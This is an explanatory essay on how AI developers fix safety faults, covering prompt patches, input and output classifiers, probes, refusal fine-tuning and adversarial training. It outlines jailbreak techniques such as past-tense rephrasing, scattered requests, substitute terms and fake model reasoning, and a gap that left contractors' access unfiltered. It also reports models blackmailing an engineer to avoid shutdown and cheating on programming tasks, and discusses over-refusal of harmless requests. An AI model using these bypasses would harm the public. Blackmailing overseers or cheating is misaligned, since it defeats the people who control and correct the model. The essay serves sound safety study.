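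To check fluency, the researchers measured perplexity, which is higher the less predictable a text is to another language model. It rose with the patch in all nine cases. For toxicity, it rose from 8.7 to 10.9 on Llama-2 and from 8.0 to 14.4 on Llama-3. For harmful requests, it rose from about 2 to about 9, but a refusal is a very different text from a compliant answer, and the reference models had the same values, to four decimal places, for all three models. This is odd for answers that the models sampled separately, and suggests either nearly identical stock refusals or a mistake in the table.

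The toxicity patches hardly changed the two Llama models' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, but Aya-23's score dropped from 49.4% to 44.0%. The researchers ran MMLU only for the toxicity patches. A model that refuses everything would also get 0% in the last three rows, and the researchers did not measure false positives for the refusal patches.

The method needs little computing and storage. Training a patch for Llama-2 took 1,079 examples and about 1.7 hours on graphics processors, against roughly 96 hours for the reference model, and the file is 4.71 megabytes instead of 13 gigabytes. But somebody has to build the reference model unless a suitable one already exists. It can come from a different family, since Aya-23 worked as the reference for both Llama models. A patch is also harder to review than a written prompt. xAI could publish Grok's instructions on GitHub,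 but a reader would learn very little from a patch's 200,000 numbers.

### Several patches at once

A server with ten software patches normally has all ten repairs. The abstract of *Patching LLMs Like Software* describes its patches as "composable", but the experiments suggest that combining repairs can weaken them. On Llama-2, a toxicity patch alone reduced the share of openings with a toxic result from 100% to 43%. The share returned to 100% when Arif and colleagues averaged that patch with one for gender bias. It was 83% when they kept the toxicity patch and trained a bias patch to go after it. The best method, training one patch on toxicity and then on bias with some of the old toxicity examples mixed in, gave 58%.

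Adding a fix for a third fault made things worse. After training against toxicity, bias and harmful requests in turn, the model safely answered 94% of harmful requests, but 85% of the toxicity openings again led to something toxic. With three separate patches in a row, those figures were 100% and 93%. Each new fix weakened the first one. A developer who used these patches would have to rerun the tests for every earlier fault after each addition, and would probably have to retrain a single patch to cover all the faults.

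### Determined attackers

Arif and colleagues also tried three kinds of jailbreak on the models they had made compliant. The first used a second model to rewrite the prompt after each failure, the second used a simplified form of an attack that adds a string of tokens to the request, and the third used ready-made templates. All three worked every time on the unpatched models and on the models with a written instruction, but never on the patched models.

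On Llama-3, the written instruction had cut unsafe answers to plain harmful requests from 68% to 28%, but it gave no protection once someone disguised the request. This suggests that a commercial chatbot's resistance to jailbreaks has to come from its training or its classifiers, and that a sentence in the prompt adds little. The models tested had unusually little resistance of their own, so the result doesn't mean that a jailbreak would succeed every time against a commercial chatbot.

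The patch's perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks, because the rewriting model had only five queries per request and nobody designed an attack specifically to defeat the patch. Arif and colleagues call the attacks adaptive, but in the stricter sense an adaptive attack is one designed around the defence. Other prompt-based defences have done badly in tests of that kind. Arif and colleagues leave stronger adaptive attacks as an open question, and recommend the patches as an interim measure between major releases that complements full safety training.

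## What can input and output classifiers fix?

Unlike a system prompt, a safety classifier does not depend on the model following instructions, and it can stop an answer that the model has already begun to write. It therefore works better than a system prompt against people who want forbidden output, as long as it can recognise that output. It helps little with a fault like an incomplete report, which contains nothing to block.

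### What the classifier reads

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a system that Anthropic built from two classifiers. The input classifier reads the user's prompt. The output classifier reads the answer as the model writes it, but not the prompt. Both are language models that the researchers fine-tuned for classification.

A classifier scores a text from 0 to 1, estimating the probability that it is harmful. The developer chooses a threshold, and the system blocks any text that scores above it. Lowering the threshold blocks more harmful requests but also more harmless ones. Moving the threshold is the crudest change a developer can make to a classifier, but also the fastest, because it requires no training.

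Chatbots display an answer while the model is still writing it. If the classifier waited for the complete answer, the user would have to wait too, so the output classifier makes a new estimate after every token. Let y be 1 if the complete answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't. After the first T′ of T tokens, the classifier estimates p(y = 1 | t₁…t_T′), and the system stops the answer as soon as an estimate exceeds τ. Sharma and colleagues trained the classifier to minimise

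λ · L_NTP + Σ L_BCE(y, p(y = 1 | t₁…t_T′)), summed over T′ = 1 to T.

L_BCE is a penalty that grows as the estimate moves away from the correct label. Because the sum includes every token, the classifier gets a lower penalty if it recognises a harmful answer early. L_NTP is the usual penalty for predicting the next token badly. The researchers kept it to stabilise training, and λ sets how much this penalty counts.

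When an output classifier stops an answer, the user keeps whatever text has already appeared. During testing, an ordinary bug in the surrounding software let people receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. One tester's report looked like a universal jailbreak until the researchers traced it to this bug, which retraining the classifier would not have fixed.

When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the system tells the user and passes the request to a weaker model instead of simply refusing. The weaker model was Claude Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity in June 2026, according to Anthropic, and Claude Opus 5 for biology by August. A student whose harmless question triggers the classifier still gets an answer, though perhaps a worse one, while someone with a harmful purpose gets help only from a model that Anthropic considers less dangerous.

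### Training on written rules

The word "constitutional" refers to a set of written rules, the constitution, that lists permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For chemical weapons, explaining high-school chemistry is permitted and helping someone acquire restricted chemicals is forbidden. Sharma and colleagues turned these rules into training data in several steps:

1. A model without refusal training wrote requests covering all the categories, then wrote harmful and harmless answers to them.
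2. Another model removed any refusals that had slipped in.
3. The researchers multiplied the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and wrapping them in known jailbreaks.
4. A model that had read descriptions of known jailbreak techniques wrote new attacks.
5. The researchers added harmless requests and answers, to teach the classifiers what to let through.

They tested two versions of the system in very different ways. The first was a prototype that they built from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They invited 405 people to attack it and offered them up to $15,000 to find a single technique that would get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The participants spent more than 3,000 hours on this, and probably about 4,700. Nobody got all ten questions answered in even half the detail that an unguarded model would give, and nobody got more than six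 answered in similar detail to an unguarded model. However, the prototype refused many more harmless requests than later versions did.

The second version used the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku and covered only chemical weapons. The system then refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts that the researchers had kept out of the training data, compared with 14% for the model alone. It also refused an additional 0.38% of real Claude traffic and increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%. These attempts came from an automated test, so the thousands of hours of human testing are evidence only about the prototype, not about this version, which used little enough computing to be practical.

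### From a new attack to an update

If someone finds a technique that gets past the classifier, the developer can retrain it. The web page for Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) includes a non-binding plan for this from October 2024. Slower classifiers would check conversations afterwards, and outside researchers would report jailbreaks for a reward. Anthropic would then retrain and test its classifiers against the new technique. If it couldn't do this immediately, it would adjust the model's prompt in the meantime, which is a form of containment.

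A developer may have only one example of a new attack, and attackers will soon vary it. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, measured how much protection an update can provide in this situation. They took six jailbreak strategies and simulated the update as follows:

1. They collected one successful prompt for each strategy.
2. A language model summarised how the prompt worked, then wrote prompts in the same style for other harmful requests. The researchers had it make 1,000 attempts per strategy.
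3. They retrained an input classifier on the collected prompts, the generated ones and a set of harmless requests.
4. They adjusted the threshold to keep the refusal rate the same as before the update, and measured refusals on real ChatGPT conversations.
5. They placed the classifier in front of each of three models (GPT-4o, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B) without changing the models' weights.

The update cut the success rate of new attacks using the same strategies by 99.6% on average. For unseen variants, such as encoding the request in a different code, the reduction was 93.6%.

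The difference between those percentages matters if an attacker can try repeatedly. Suppose the original attack and a variant each worked half the time before the update, and afterward the original works 0.2% of the time and the variant 3.2%. If attempts are independent, the attacker needs about 350 tries with the original for a 50% chance of succeeding at least once, but only about 22 with the variant.

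Peng and colleagues also tried updates that needed fewer resources than retraining a classifier. In one, a language model wrote text-matching rules, which block prompts containing particular patterns of characters. With a single example per strategy, these rules cut the success rate of the original strategies more than fifteenfold, but they did much worse on the variants. The retrained classifier had apparently learned something more general than the wording. Generating more prompts per example also improved the defences considerably.

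These results are from 2024, on models that are now old. The researchers chose the variants in advance, so nobody designed an attack against the updated classifier. They also assumed that the developer would notice successful jailbreaks. But a careful attacker has good reason not to publish an attack, and a developer who never sees it has no example to start from.

Anthropic did this in June 2026, when it trained a classifier to block the technique that Amazon had reported. Retraining can also correct the opposite error, where a classifier flags harmless requests. After Anthropic retrained Fable 5's biology classifier in August 2026, the system passed about 85% fewer biology requests to the weaker model in Anthropic's tests.

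### When the classifier lacks the information

Some attacks call for a different classifier design. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found two weaknesses in using separate input and output classifiers. Attackers could scatter a harmful request among harmless-looking parts of a long prompt and have the model put it back together. They could also get the model to answer in substitute terms that looked innocent to anyone who hadn't read the question. The output classifier wasn't given the question, so no amount of training examples could supply the information it needed to catch these answers.

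These attacks also made the model less competent. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, but it scored 32.3% and 49% under two of these attacks. An attacker would therefore get answers with more mistakes, which is a serious problem for somebody who can't check them. But because the two scores differed, the researchers expected that attackers could find techniques that reduce the model's competence less.

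Their solution was an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt. They paid people to attack it and counted high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning techniques that got the model to answer more than five of eight weapons questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model gave. They later tested a two-stage system that uses less compute in the same way.

| System | Attack queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per million queries |
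|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 |
| Two-stage exchange classifiers | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 |

The rate fell by about half, but the counts are small. If the exchange classifier were no better than the old system, it would still do at least this well by chance about one time in four. Other evidence also favours the exchange classifier. Four techniques got answers to all eight questions from the old system, after an average of 27 hours of work. Only one technique did so with the exchange classifier, and it took 100 hours to find.

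The exchange classifier used about 50% more compute than the old pair. Cunningham and colleagues reduced this by having a small classifier read every exchange and pass the suspicious ones, about 10% of the traffic, to a better classifier that makes the decision. The small classifier uses about a third as much compute as the better one, so the average exchange takes 1/3 + 1/10, or about 43%, of the compute needed to run the better one every time. A false alarm from the small classifier only triggers a second check, so the developer can set its threshold low.

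They saved even more with a linear probe, which has no language model of its own. While the main model writes, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, for every token. The probe multiplies each of these numbers by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability:

p = σ(W·ψₜ + b),

where ψₜ stands for the activations at token t, W and b are the learned numbers, and σ does the conversion. Since the main model has to compute ψₜ anyway, the probe costs almost nothing. One odd token can produce a high score by accident, so the researchers averaged over several consecutive tokens before the conversion.

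A probe also has access to the model's internal workings, so the proof by Ball and colleagues about fast outside filters does not cover it. However, a probe is less independent of the main model. A developer can put the same external classifier in front of a new checkpoint, but will normally need a new probe because the checkpoint's activations are different.

In the final system, a probe screens all traffic, and a second stage combines a probe with an external classifier. The system uses a fortieth of the compute of the exchange classifier and roughly a twenty-seventh of the compute of the old pair. When the researchers ran it on real traffic with blocking turned off, it flagged 0.05% of exchanges. In 1,700 hours of attacks, nobody found a technique that got all eight questions answered in detail comparable to an unguarded model's answers.

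That result is encouraging, but paid testers had also found no universal jailbreak for the two-stage system without probes. Experts outside the programme then found some, using automated tools and considerable effort. Whether a bounty programme receives reports of successful attacks depends partly on who takes part.

### Blocking harmless requests on purpose

Developers can make a classifier harder to fool by having it block requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic calls the range of such requests the safety margin. It sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories. Fable 5's classifiers should block prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, and "high-risk dual use", such as developing exploits, which attackers and professional testers both do. They should allow benign work like debugging. The fourth category, "low-risk dual use", falls in between and includes finding vulnerabilities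 that other models can find too. Anthropic doesn't consider these requests very worrying but still blocks a large share of them.

The margin works because a disguise usually has to change how the request looks to the classifier. Suppose a plainly harmful request scores 0.95 and an attacker's rewording lowers its score to 0.55. The reworded request would get past a threshold of 0.8. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 would block it, but would also block every harmless request that scores between 0.3 and 0.8.

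A margin also makes some jailbreaks less serious. If a jailbreak only gets answers to requests inside the margin, the attacker gains something Anthropic would have preferred to allow if it could have told the cases apart. Anthropic put all the jailbreaks reported for Fable 5 by the end of June 2026 in this group. But the company decides where the margin begins and ends, so such a classification is more convincing when outsiders have checked it.

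The margin can serve as containment while the developer works on something more precise. Fable 5 launched in June 2026 with almost all biology requests blocked. According to Anthropic, waiting for a better classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. The retraining in August narrowed the margin, but requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model. Anthropic concedes that Fable 5 is therefore not yet usable for professional biology research.

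### Ten million requests

Harmful requests are rare, so most of the requests that even a very accurate classifier blocks will be harmless. Suppose a service receives 10 million requests, of which 100 are harmful, and its classifier catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 0.1% of the others. It will block 95 harmful requests and about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 1% of its blocks will be correct.

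The next table keeps the 100 harmful requests and the 95% detection rate and changes only the false positive rate. The first two false positive rates are close to the figures for Anthropic's 2025 and 2026 systems, if nearly all of the traffic those systems stopped or flagged was harmless.

| False positive rate | Wrong blocks | Correct blocks | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
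| 0.38% | 38,000 | 95 | 0.2% |
| 0.05% | 5,000 | 95 | 1.9% |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 95 | 8.7% |
| 0.001% | 100 | 95 | 49% |

Raising the detection rate from 95% to 99% would stop four more harmful requests but wrongly block a few thousand more harmless ones. That might well be justified when the harmful requests seek help with a biological weapon, but hardly when they ask for a rude joke.

These numbers also limit what a developer can do after a block. Closing an account after a single block would mostly punish innocent people, and reviewing every block by hand means reading thousands of harmless conversations to find 95 harmful ones. Handing the request to a weaker model is much milder, so a wide safety margin is easier to justify.

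An average rate can also hide how unevenly a classifier's mistaken blocks are spread across topics. If 0.5% of all requests concern biology and the classifier wrongly blocks only biology requests, an overall rate of 0.1% means that it wrongly blocks one biology request in five. A biologist might give up on the product even though most users would never notice the classifier.

### Harmful work in harmless parts

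An exchange classifier can often catch a request that someone has scattered across one prompt, because the model has to reassemble the pieces to answer. This doesn't help if the pieces arrive in separate conversations and the person combines the answers. Each conversation may then look just like a student's or a researcher's. Anthropic warns that sophisticated actors already disguise dangerous tasks as ordinary research, and in biology such tasks often have legitimate purposes. Making a live vaccine, for instance, requires growing the pathogen it protects against.

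Retraining the classifier to block harmful requests that look like legitimate research would block the research too. Anthropic also looks beyond single exchanges, by analysing patterns of misuse after the fact and restricting some capabilities to customers it has checked. Neither measure can stop an individual answer in time if nothing in that exchange looks wrong.

The need for many answers protects against some attackers. Sharma and colleagues concentrated on universal jailbreaks because a non-expert who wants to build a weapon needs reliable, detailed help with a long series of steps. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Mowshowitz doubts that this focus covers the danger. He argues that a group might lack only one or a few things, and a single conversation could then make a substantial difference. If so, a test that counts only techniques that get most of the questions answered will understate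 the risk. Even in the test of the 2025 prototype, participants extracted some harmful information.

### Eleven months without a filter

A classifier can block only the requests that reach it. Anthropic disclosed a large gap of this kind in its *Risk Report* (August 2026). The company uses contractors, found through outside vendors, to converse with its models and give feedback on the answers. It first released models with blocking classifiers for biological weapons in May 2025, but those classifiers did not run on the contractors' platforms until April 2026.

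About 50,000 contractors had access to the models and generated roughly 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Most of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations. The vendors had vetted them, but Anthropic concedes that someone planning an attack could probably have got a job at one of the vendors.

The cause was a software setting, meant only for internal use, that turned off the blocking. It also turned off the logging, so flagged conversations never reached a reviewer. This helps explain how the gap lasted eleven months. A classifier that fails to recognise a new jailbreak may still leave a record that a slower check can examine later, but here the staff had to go back to the raw transcripts.

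Anthropic then had Claude Sonnet 5 read everything the contractors and its own teams had typed on these platforms during the period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 came from deliberate safety testing, and 62 came from neither. Employees read those 62 and a random 30 of the testing transcripts. They found a handful of conversations that could have served either a good or a bad purpose, but no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased the risk to the public, partly because most of the conversations were short. That conclusion depends on Claude Sonnet 5 having flagged the conversations that mattered.

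Anthropic had published an earlier risk report in February 2026, while the gap was still open, without considering these platforms. It has since raised its assessment of the risk at that time from "very low" to "low". The Next Web describes a second failure on the same platforms. A few contractors exploited a flaw to obtain a key that gave them access to other models. For about two weeks, these included Claude Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, with no biology classifiers that could block anything. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip and cut off access within 90 minutes.

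Mowshowitz concludes that if someone claims to have got around the classifiers, there is a good chance that they reached the model by a route the classifiers don't cover and did not need a jailbreak. Gaps like this are ordinary software faults that engineers can patch. Engineers can also test for them by taking a request that the classifier reliably blocks and sending it through every route to the model. But this test covers only the routes that somebody has listed, and Anthropic now thinks it more likely that there are similar gaps it doesn't know about.

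## What does refusal fine-tuning fix, and how far does it generalise?

Refusal fine-tuning changes the model's weights, so the refusals still work if somebody switches off the classifiers. It can reliably teach the model to refuse the kinds of request in its training examples. How far the fix generalises beyond those varies widely, and researchers only partly understand why.

### How a model learns to refuse

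In the simplest method, supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate written answers:

1. The developer collects harmful requests and pairs each request, x, with a refusal, r.
2. For each token of the refusal, the model reads the request and the refusal up to that point, and gives a probability for every possible next token.
3. An algorithm calculates the loss, −Σ log p(rₜ | x, r₍before t₎), by adding up a penalty for each token. A token to which the model gave a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1, and one to which it gave 0.01 adds about 4.6.
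4. The algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss, then moves on to more examples.

Developers usually combine this with preference training. In one form, the model writes its own answers, a second model scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. In another, the algorithm learns directly from pairs of better and worse answers, as it did when training the patches that go in front of a prompt.

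Both methods can teach a model to refuse too much. The same weights handle every request, so an adjustment that makes "I cannot" more likely after a question about making a bomb may also make it more likely after a question about defusing one. Researchers call these false positives over-refusals. To limit them, developers mix in harmless requests with helpful answers. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, minimised

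α × (loss on refusals) + (1 − α) × (loss on harmless answers),

with α set to 0.2. For the harmless part, they used answers that the model itself had given before the new training. Any drift away from its old behaviour on ordinary requests therefore increased the loss.

### The past tense

No developer can write an example for every possible wording, so refusal training has to generalise from the examples it has. It often does, and models that learn to refuse in one language tend to refuse in others too. But Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) showed in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* that simply rephrasing requests in the past tense defeated the training of most leading models. They took 100 harmful requests and had a language model rephrase each one as a question about the past, with up to 20 attempts per request. The share of requests that got a harmful answer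 from GPT-4o rose from 1% to 88%, and a single attempt was enough for 57%. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the share rose from 0% to 53%.

These figures depend on which model judged the answers, and a second judge put GPT-4o at 65%. The future tense also worked, but less well, at 61% for GPT-4o and 5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This may be because the models had learned to treat questions about history as harmless, or because their training data contained more harmful requests about the future than about the past.

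GPT-4o was the newer model, yet it did slightly worse on this test than GPT-3.5 Turbo, which gave harmful answers to 74% of the requests. GPT-4o did much better against an older attack, which adds an optimised string of characters to the request. These strings worked on 47% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo but only 1% of requests to GPT-4o. OpenAI had apparently fixed the attack it knew about, but the fix did not protect GPT-4o against the newer one.

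Andriushchenko and Flammarion then tried to repair the weakness by fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense versions of 50 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal. They tested it on 50 other requests. Every run used the same number of refusal examples, mixed with a different number of ordinary conversations. They measured over-refusal on 100 harmless requests about the same sensitive topics.

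| Ordinary conversations added | Share of training data | Past-tense attack success | Over-refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | 74% | 3% |
| About 19,300 | 98% | 24% | 6% |
| About 7,500 | 95% | 0% | 22% |
| About 3,500 | 90% | 2% | 32% |
| About 900 | 70% | 0% | 61% |

The missing past-tense examples were easy to add, and the fix also worked on harmful requests that the model had not seen in training. But the first training mix that stopped the attack completely also made the model refuse more than a fifth of borderline requests. Ordinary users ask few borderline questions, so the model would refuse a smaller share of their requests, and Andriushchenko and Flammarion expected more data to improve the trade-off. However, the test covered only the gap they had just found, and there was no reason to think it was the last. OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1-mini and o1-preview,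 which write out their reasoning before they answer, still gave harmful answers to 84% and 78% of the past-tense requests, though these answers were often less useful.

### The first few tokens

Qi and colleagues found a more general reason why refusals from this period were so easy to get around. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96% of its answers to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". To test how much of the model's safety depended on those opening words, the researchers took the version of Llama-2 without any safety training and forced its answers to begin with an apology and "but I cannot". The share of harmful answers dropped from 69% to 2%, and for Google's Gemma-7B from 85% to 1%. Models learn in pretraining that a text that starts with a refusal usually continues as one, so safety training only has to teach them to start with a refusal.

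The models' probabilities suggest that this is roughly what happened. Qi and colleagues used KL divergence to compare the trained and untrained versions token by token on harmful answers. The two differed a lot over the first few tokens and much less after that.

The training methods explain why. Let h be a harmful answer and h₁ its first token. Then

p(h | x) = p(h₁ | x) × p(rest of h | x, h₁).

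Training can make the whole product tiny by shrinking only the first factor, the probability that the model begins a harmful answer, while the second, the probability that it continues once it has begun, stays near 1. Supervised fine-tuning doesn't correct this, because people don't write examples in which somebody starts explaining how to build a bomb and then refuses halfway through. Preference training doesn't correct it either. Once the model nearly always opens with a refusal, it hardly ever begins a harmful answer, so it is hardly ever penalised for continuing one.

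An attacker who can get the model past the opening words of its reply therefore meets little resistance. The same shallowness helps explain why customers' fine-tuning can remove refusals so quickly.

Qi and colleagues tried to fix this by creating training examples of a kind that people don't write. They took 256 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer and a refusal. Half of the time, they trained the model on the refusal as usual. The other half of the time, they gave it between 1 and 100 tokens of the harmful answer and trained it to continue with the refusal. The resulting text switches abruptly to a refusal mid-sentence, but it trains exactly the second factor in the equation. The next table gives attack success rates on the same 330 harmful requests before and after this training.

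| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimised string added to the request | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Unusual settings for picking tokens | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The model remained about as useful as before, winning 49.5% of comparisons with a reference model, down from 51.8%. The fix targeted a cause rather than one wording, and it helped against several attacks. It worked far better against supplied openings, which the new examples closely resembled, than against the optimised strings, whose success rate only halved.

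Later work has made refusals deeper. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that preference training with examples in a planned order suppressed unsafe answers about three times as strongly as the standard method, and the effect was still strong between the 20th and the 100th token. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a model's activations contain increasingly clear signs of harm as a harmful answer gets longer. These signs are much easier to detect if researchers insert the marker that normally opens the model's turn. So the model may already have the information it needs to stop halfway, even if it was never trained to use it.

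### Training against an automated attacker

Instead of waiting for someone to discover a gap like the past tense, a developer can search for gaps automatically and train on whatever turns up. This is adversarial training. OpenAI used an early version to find and fix attacks on its Atlas browser agent, as it described in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025). Its current attacker is a language model called GPT-Red, which OpenAI trained with about as much computing power as some of its largest runs of training after pretraining. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes the loop, which mainly targets prompt injection:

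1. OpenAI builds a simulated task, such as reading a web page or handling email, and defines what the attacker controls and what counts as a successful attack.
2. GPT-Red writes an attack, observes how a defending model responds, and tries again.
3. GPT-Red gets a reward if the defender fails. The defender gets a reward if it resists the attack and also completes its original task.
4. Training adjusts both, so a stronger defender forces GPT-Red to find different attacks.
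5. Once GPT-Red has finished training, it writes attacks for the training of the next model that OpenAI will release.

The second half of the defender's reward discourages over-refusal, as harmless examples do in ordinary refusal training, because a defender that refuses every task earns nothing. OpenAI tested separately for over-refusal and found that the model's normal abilities were unaffected.

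GPT-Red successfully attacked GPT-5.1 in 84% of a set of scenarios that GPT-Red had not trained on, compared with 13% for human testers. It also got an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office to slash a price and cancel another customer's order.

The training also worked well. An early version of GPT-Red discovered a class of attack that succeeded more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1. On GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, it succeeds less than 10% of the time. OpenAI says that only about one in 2,000 of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections still works on this model. If attempts were independent, an attacker with that success rate would need about 1,400 tries for an even chance of succeeding at least once.

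But this last figure measures the model against the attacker that helped to train it. GPT-Red finished training before it wrote attacks for GPT-5.6, so it couldn't learn from the new model's defences. A version trained further against GPT-5.6 would probably do better. OpenAI reports that it kept finding new threats as it scaled up the training. GPT-Red is also weak at attacks that unfold over several exchanges and limited at attacks hidden in images, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). A model learns little about attacks that its attacker can't write, which is one reason OpenAI still employs human testers.

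### Who is speaking?

An automated attacker makes the list of training cases far longer, but the model may not learn anything more general from it. *The Illusion of Role Separation* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) examines this question for prompt injection. A model might resist an instruction on a web page because it has learned that web pages have no authority to give orders, or only because it has learned to detect a familiar kind of attack. Either model would pass a test of familiar attacks, but only the first would resist an unfamiliar one.

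In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) studied how models internally represent the source of a piece of text. The software around a model marks each piece of text with a role, such as user, tool output or the model's own reasoning. Users can't type these markers, so they should be a secure way to tell who is speaking. The researchers placed identical copies of neutral web text inside the markers for different roles, then trained linear probes to recognise the role from the model's activations. Since the text was the same each time, the probes could only learn the effect of the markers.

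The researchers then ran the probes on an ordinary conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b, one of OpenAI's downloadable models. With the correct markers, the probe identified the model's reasoning as reasoning with an average probability of 85%. This figure was 83% when the researchers removed all the markers, and 85% when they marked the whole conversation as user text. The model evidently represented this text as its own reasoning because of how it was written, and the markers made almost no difference.

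Attackers can exploit this with text that imitates the model's reasoning. Ye and colleagues tested it on six OpenAI models that gave harmful answers to at most 4% of plain requests and standard jailbreaks. The imitation succeeded about 60% of the time on average, and between 17% and 52% on the GPT-5 models. Absurd arguments in the fake reasoning worked about as well as plausible ones. When the researchers kept the arguments but changed the style, success fell from 61% to 10%. In a separate test with 1,000 ordinary prompt injections, success rose from 2% for the commands the model confused least with user text to 70% for those it confused most.

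They conclude that current defences memorise known attacks and leave the underlying confusion in place, which makes prompt injection a "perpetual whack-a-mole problem". Their experiments are good evidence for the confusion, but "perpetual" is a prediction they made before GPT-5.6 came out. The class of attack that OpenAI reduced from over 95% to under 10% also used fake reasoning, so defences have mostly worked against at least this class.

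OpenAI's figures don't show whether GPT-5.6 has become better at telling roles apart, because they measure only the model's behaviour. Ye and colleagues write that the leading models now mostly resist fake reasoning, but seem to do so by rejecting reasoning that doesn't sound like their own. That would still be a judgement based on style, and it may have side effects, since a reasoning model has to rely on its own conclusions to get anything done.

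### Teaching reasons

Anthropic was able to compare narrow and broad training on a different kind of fault. In 2025 it tested Claude and other models as agents in fictional dilemmas. In one, the model learned that it was about to be shut down and had the means to blackmail the engineer responsible. Models from several companies sometimes resorted to blackmail. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to train this behaviour out of Claude.

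Researchers first tried the most direct method. They generated about 10,000 dilemmas similar to the test and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on answers in which the model behaved well. This reduced the rate of misconduct only from 22% to 15%.

Next they changed the answers. They had the model generate them with extra instructions, such as to think carefully about its role and to respect human decisions. They removed these instructions before training, so that the new model would learn to reason this way without them. The answers now explained why the bad option was wrong instead of passing over it, and the rate fell to 3%.

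Finally, they tried examples that looked quite different from the test. In these, a user has an ethical dilemma, such as whether to get around a rule for a good purpose, and the model gives advice. The model has no tools, and nobody threatens to shut it down.

| Training data | Size in tokens | Misconduct on the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the test, good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
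| Dilemmas like the test, good behaviour with reasons | about 30 million | 3% |
| The same, in larger quantity | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users on ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on the advice achieved the same result as training on the largest set of test-like cases, with about a twenty-eighth of the data. It also did better on a separate automated audit of the model's behaviour, where training on test-like cases had brought no general improvement. The quality of the advice was crucial, and a model rewrote each answer to match the constitution, Anthropic's long statement of how Claude should behave and why (a different document from the classifiers' rules). Without this rewriting, the rate was 19%.

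The same contrast appeared in released models. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on test-like dilemmas, and its blackmail rate was close to zero. But in situations very different from those dilemmas, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had the broader training. Training on test-like cases is therefore not only narrow but also means developers can no longer rely on the test to reveal the fault, because the score improves while most of the fault remains.

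Kutasov and colleagues think the fault arose because the earlier safety training consisted almost entirely of chat, with no tools for the model to use, so when Claude acted as an agent, it relied on what it had learned in pretraining from dramatic stories, in which many AIs behave badly. In keeping with this, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Adding descriptions of tools to ordinary harmful chat requests made the training more effective, even though the tools were of no use there. Training on documents about the constitution and on stories about admirable AIs also helped, and in one experiment the two together cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

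This may also explain why models can learn different rules from identical examples. A thousand refusals are compatible with many rules, from "avoid these words" to "don't help people hurt others", and the loss is no lower for the one the developer had in mind. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, trained models on documents discussing the principles they should follow before giving them any examples of good behaviour. Two models given the same examples could end up with different values, depending on which documents they were trained on first.

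### A list or a disposition?

If Kutasov and colleagues are right, a developer can teach a model a general disposition to behave well without listing every case. The strongest evidence for this from another company is *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, by Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI. They replaced 5% of a model's usual training data with difficult conversations, in which they rewarded traits like honesty and caution. Compared with a model that had the same amount of ordinary training, the new one did better on 44 of 53 tests that other researchers or teams had built for other purposes. The improvement was statistically significant on 30 tests, and the new model did significantly worse on three.

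The researchers then limited the special 5% to conversations about health. The model still improved on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. For example, its score for not cheating on impossible programming tasks rose from 0.14 to 0.40, where 1 is perfect. That is a large gain from health conversations alone, but it is far from a complete fix. In another control, the researchers kept the conversations from all fields but rewarded general helpfulness. The gains disappeared, so they came from what the training rewarded, not the topics.

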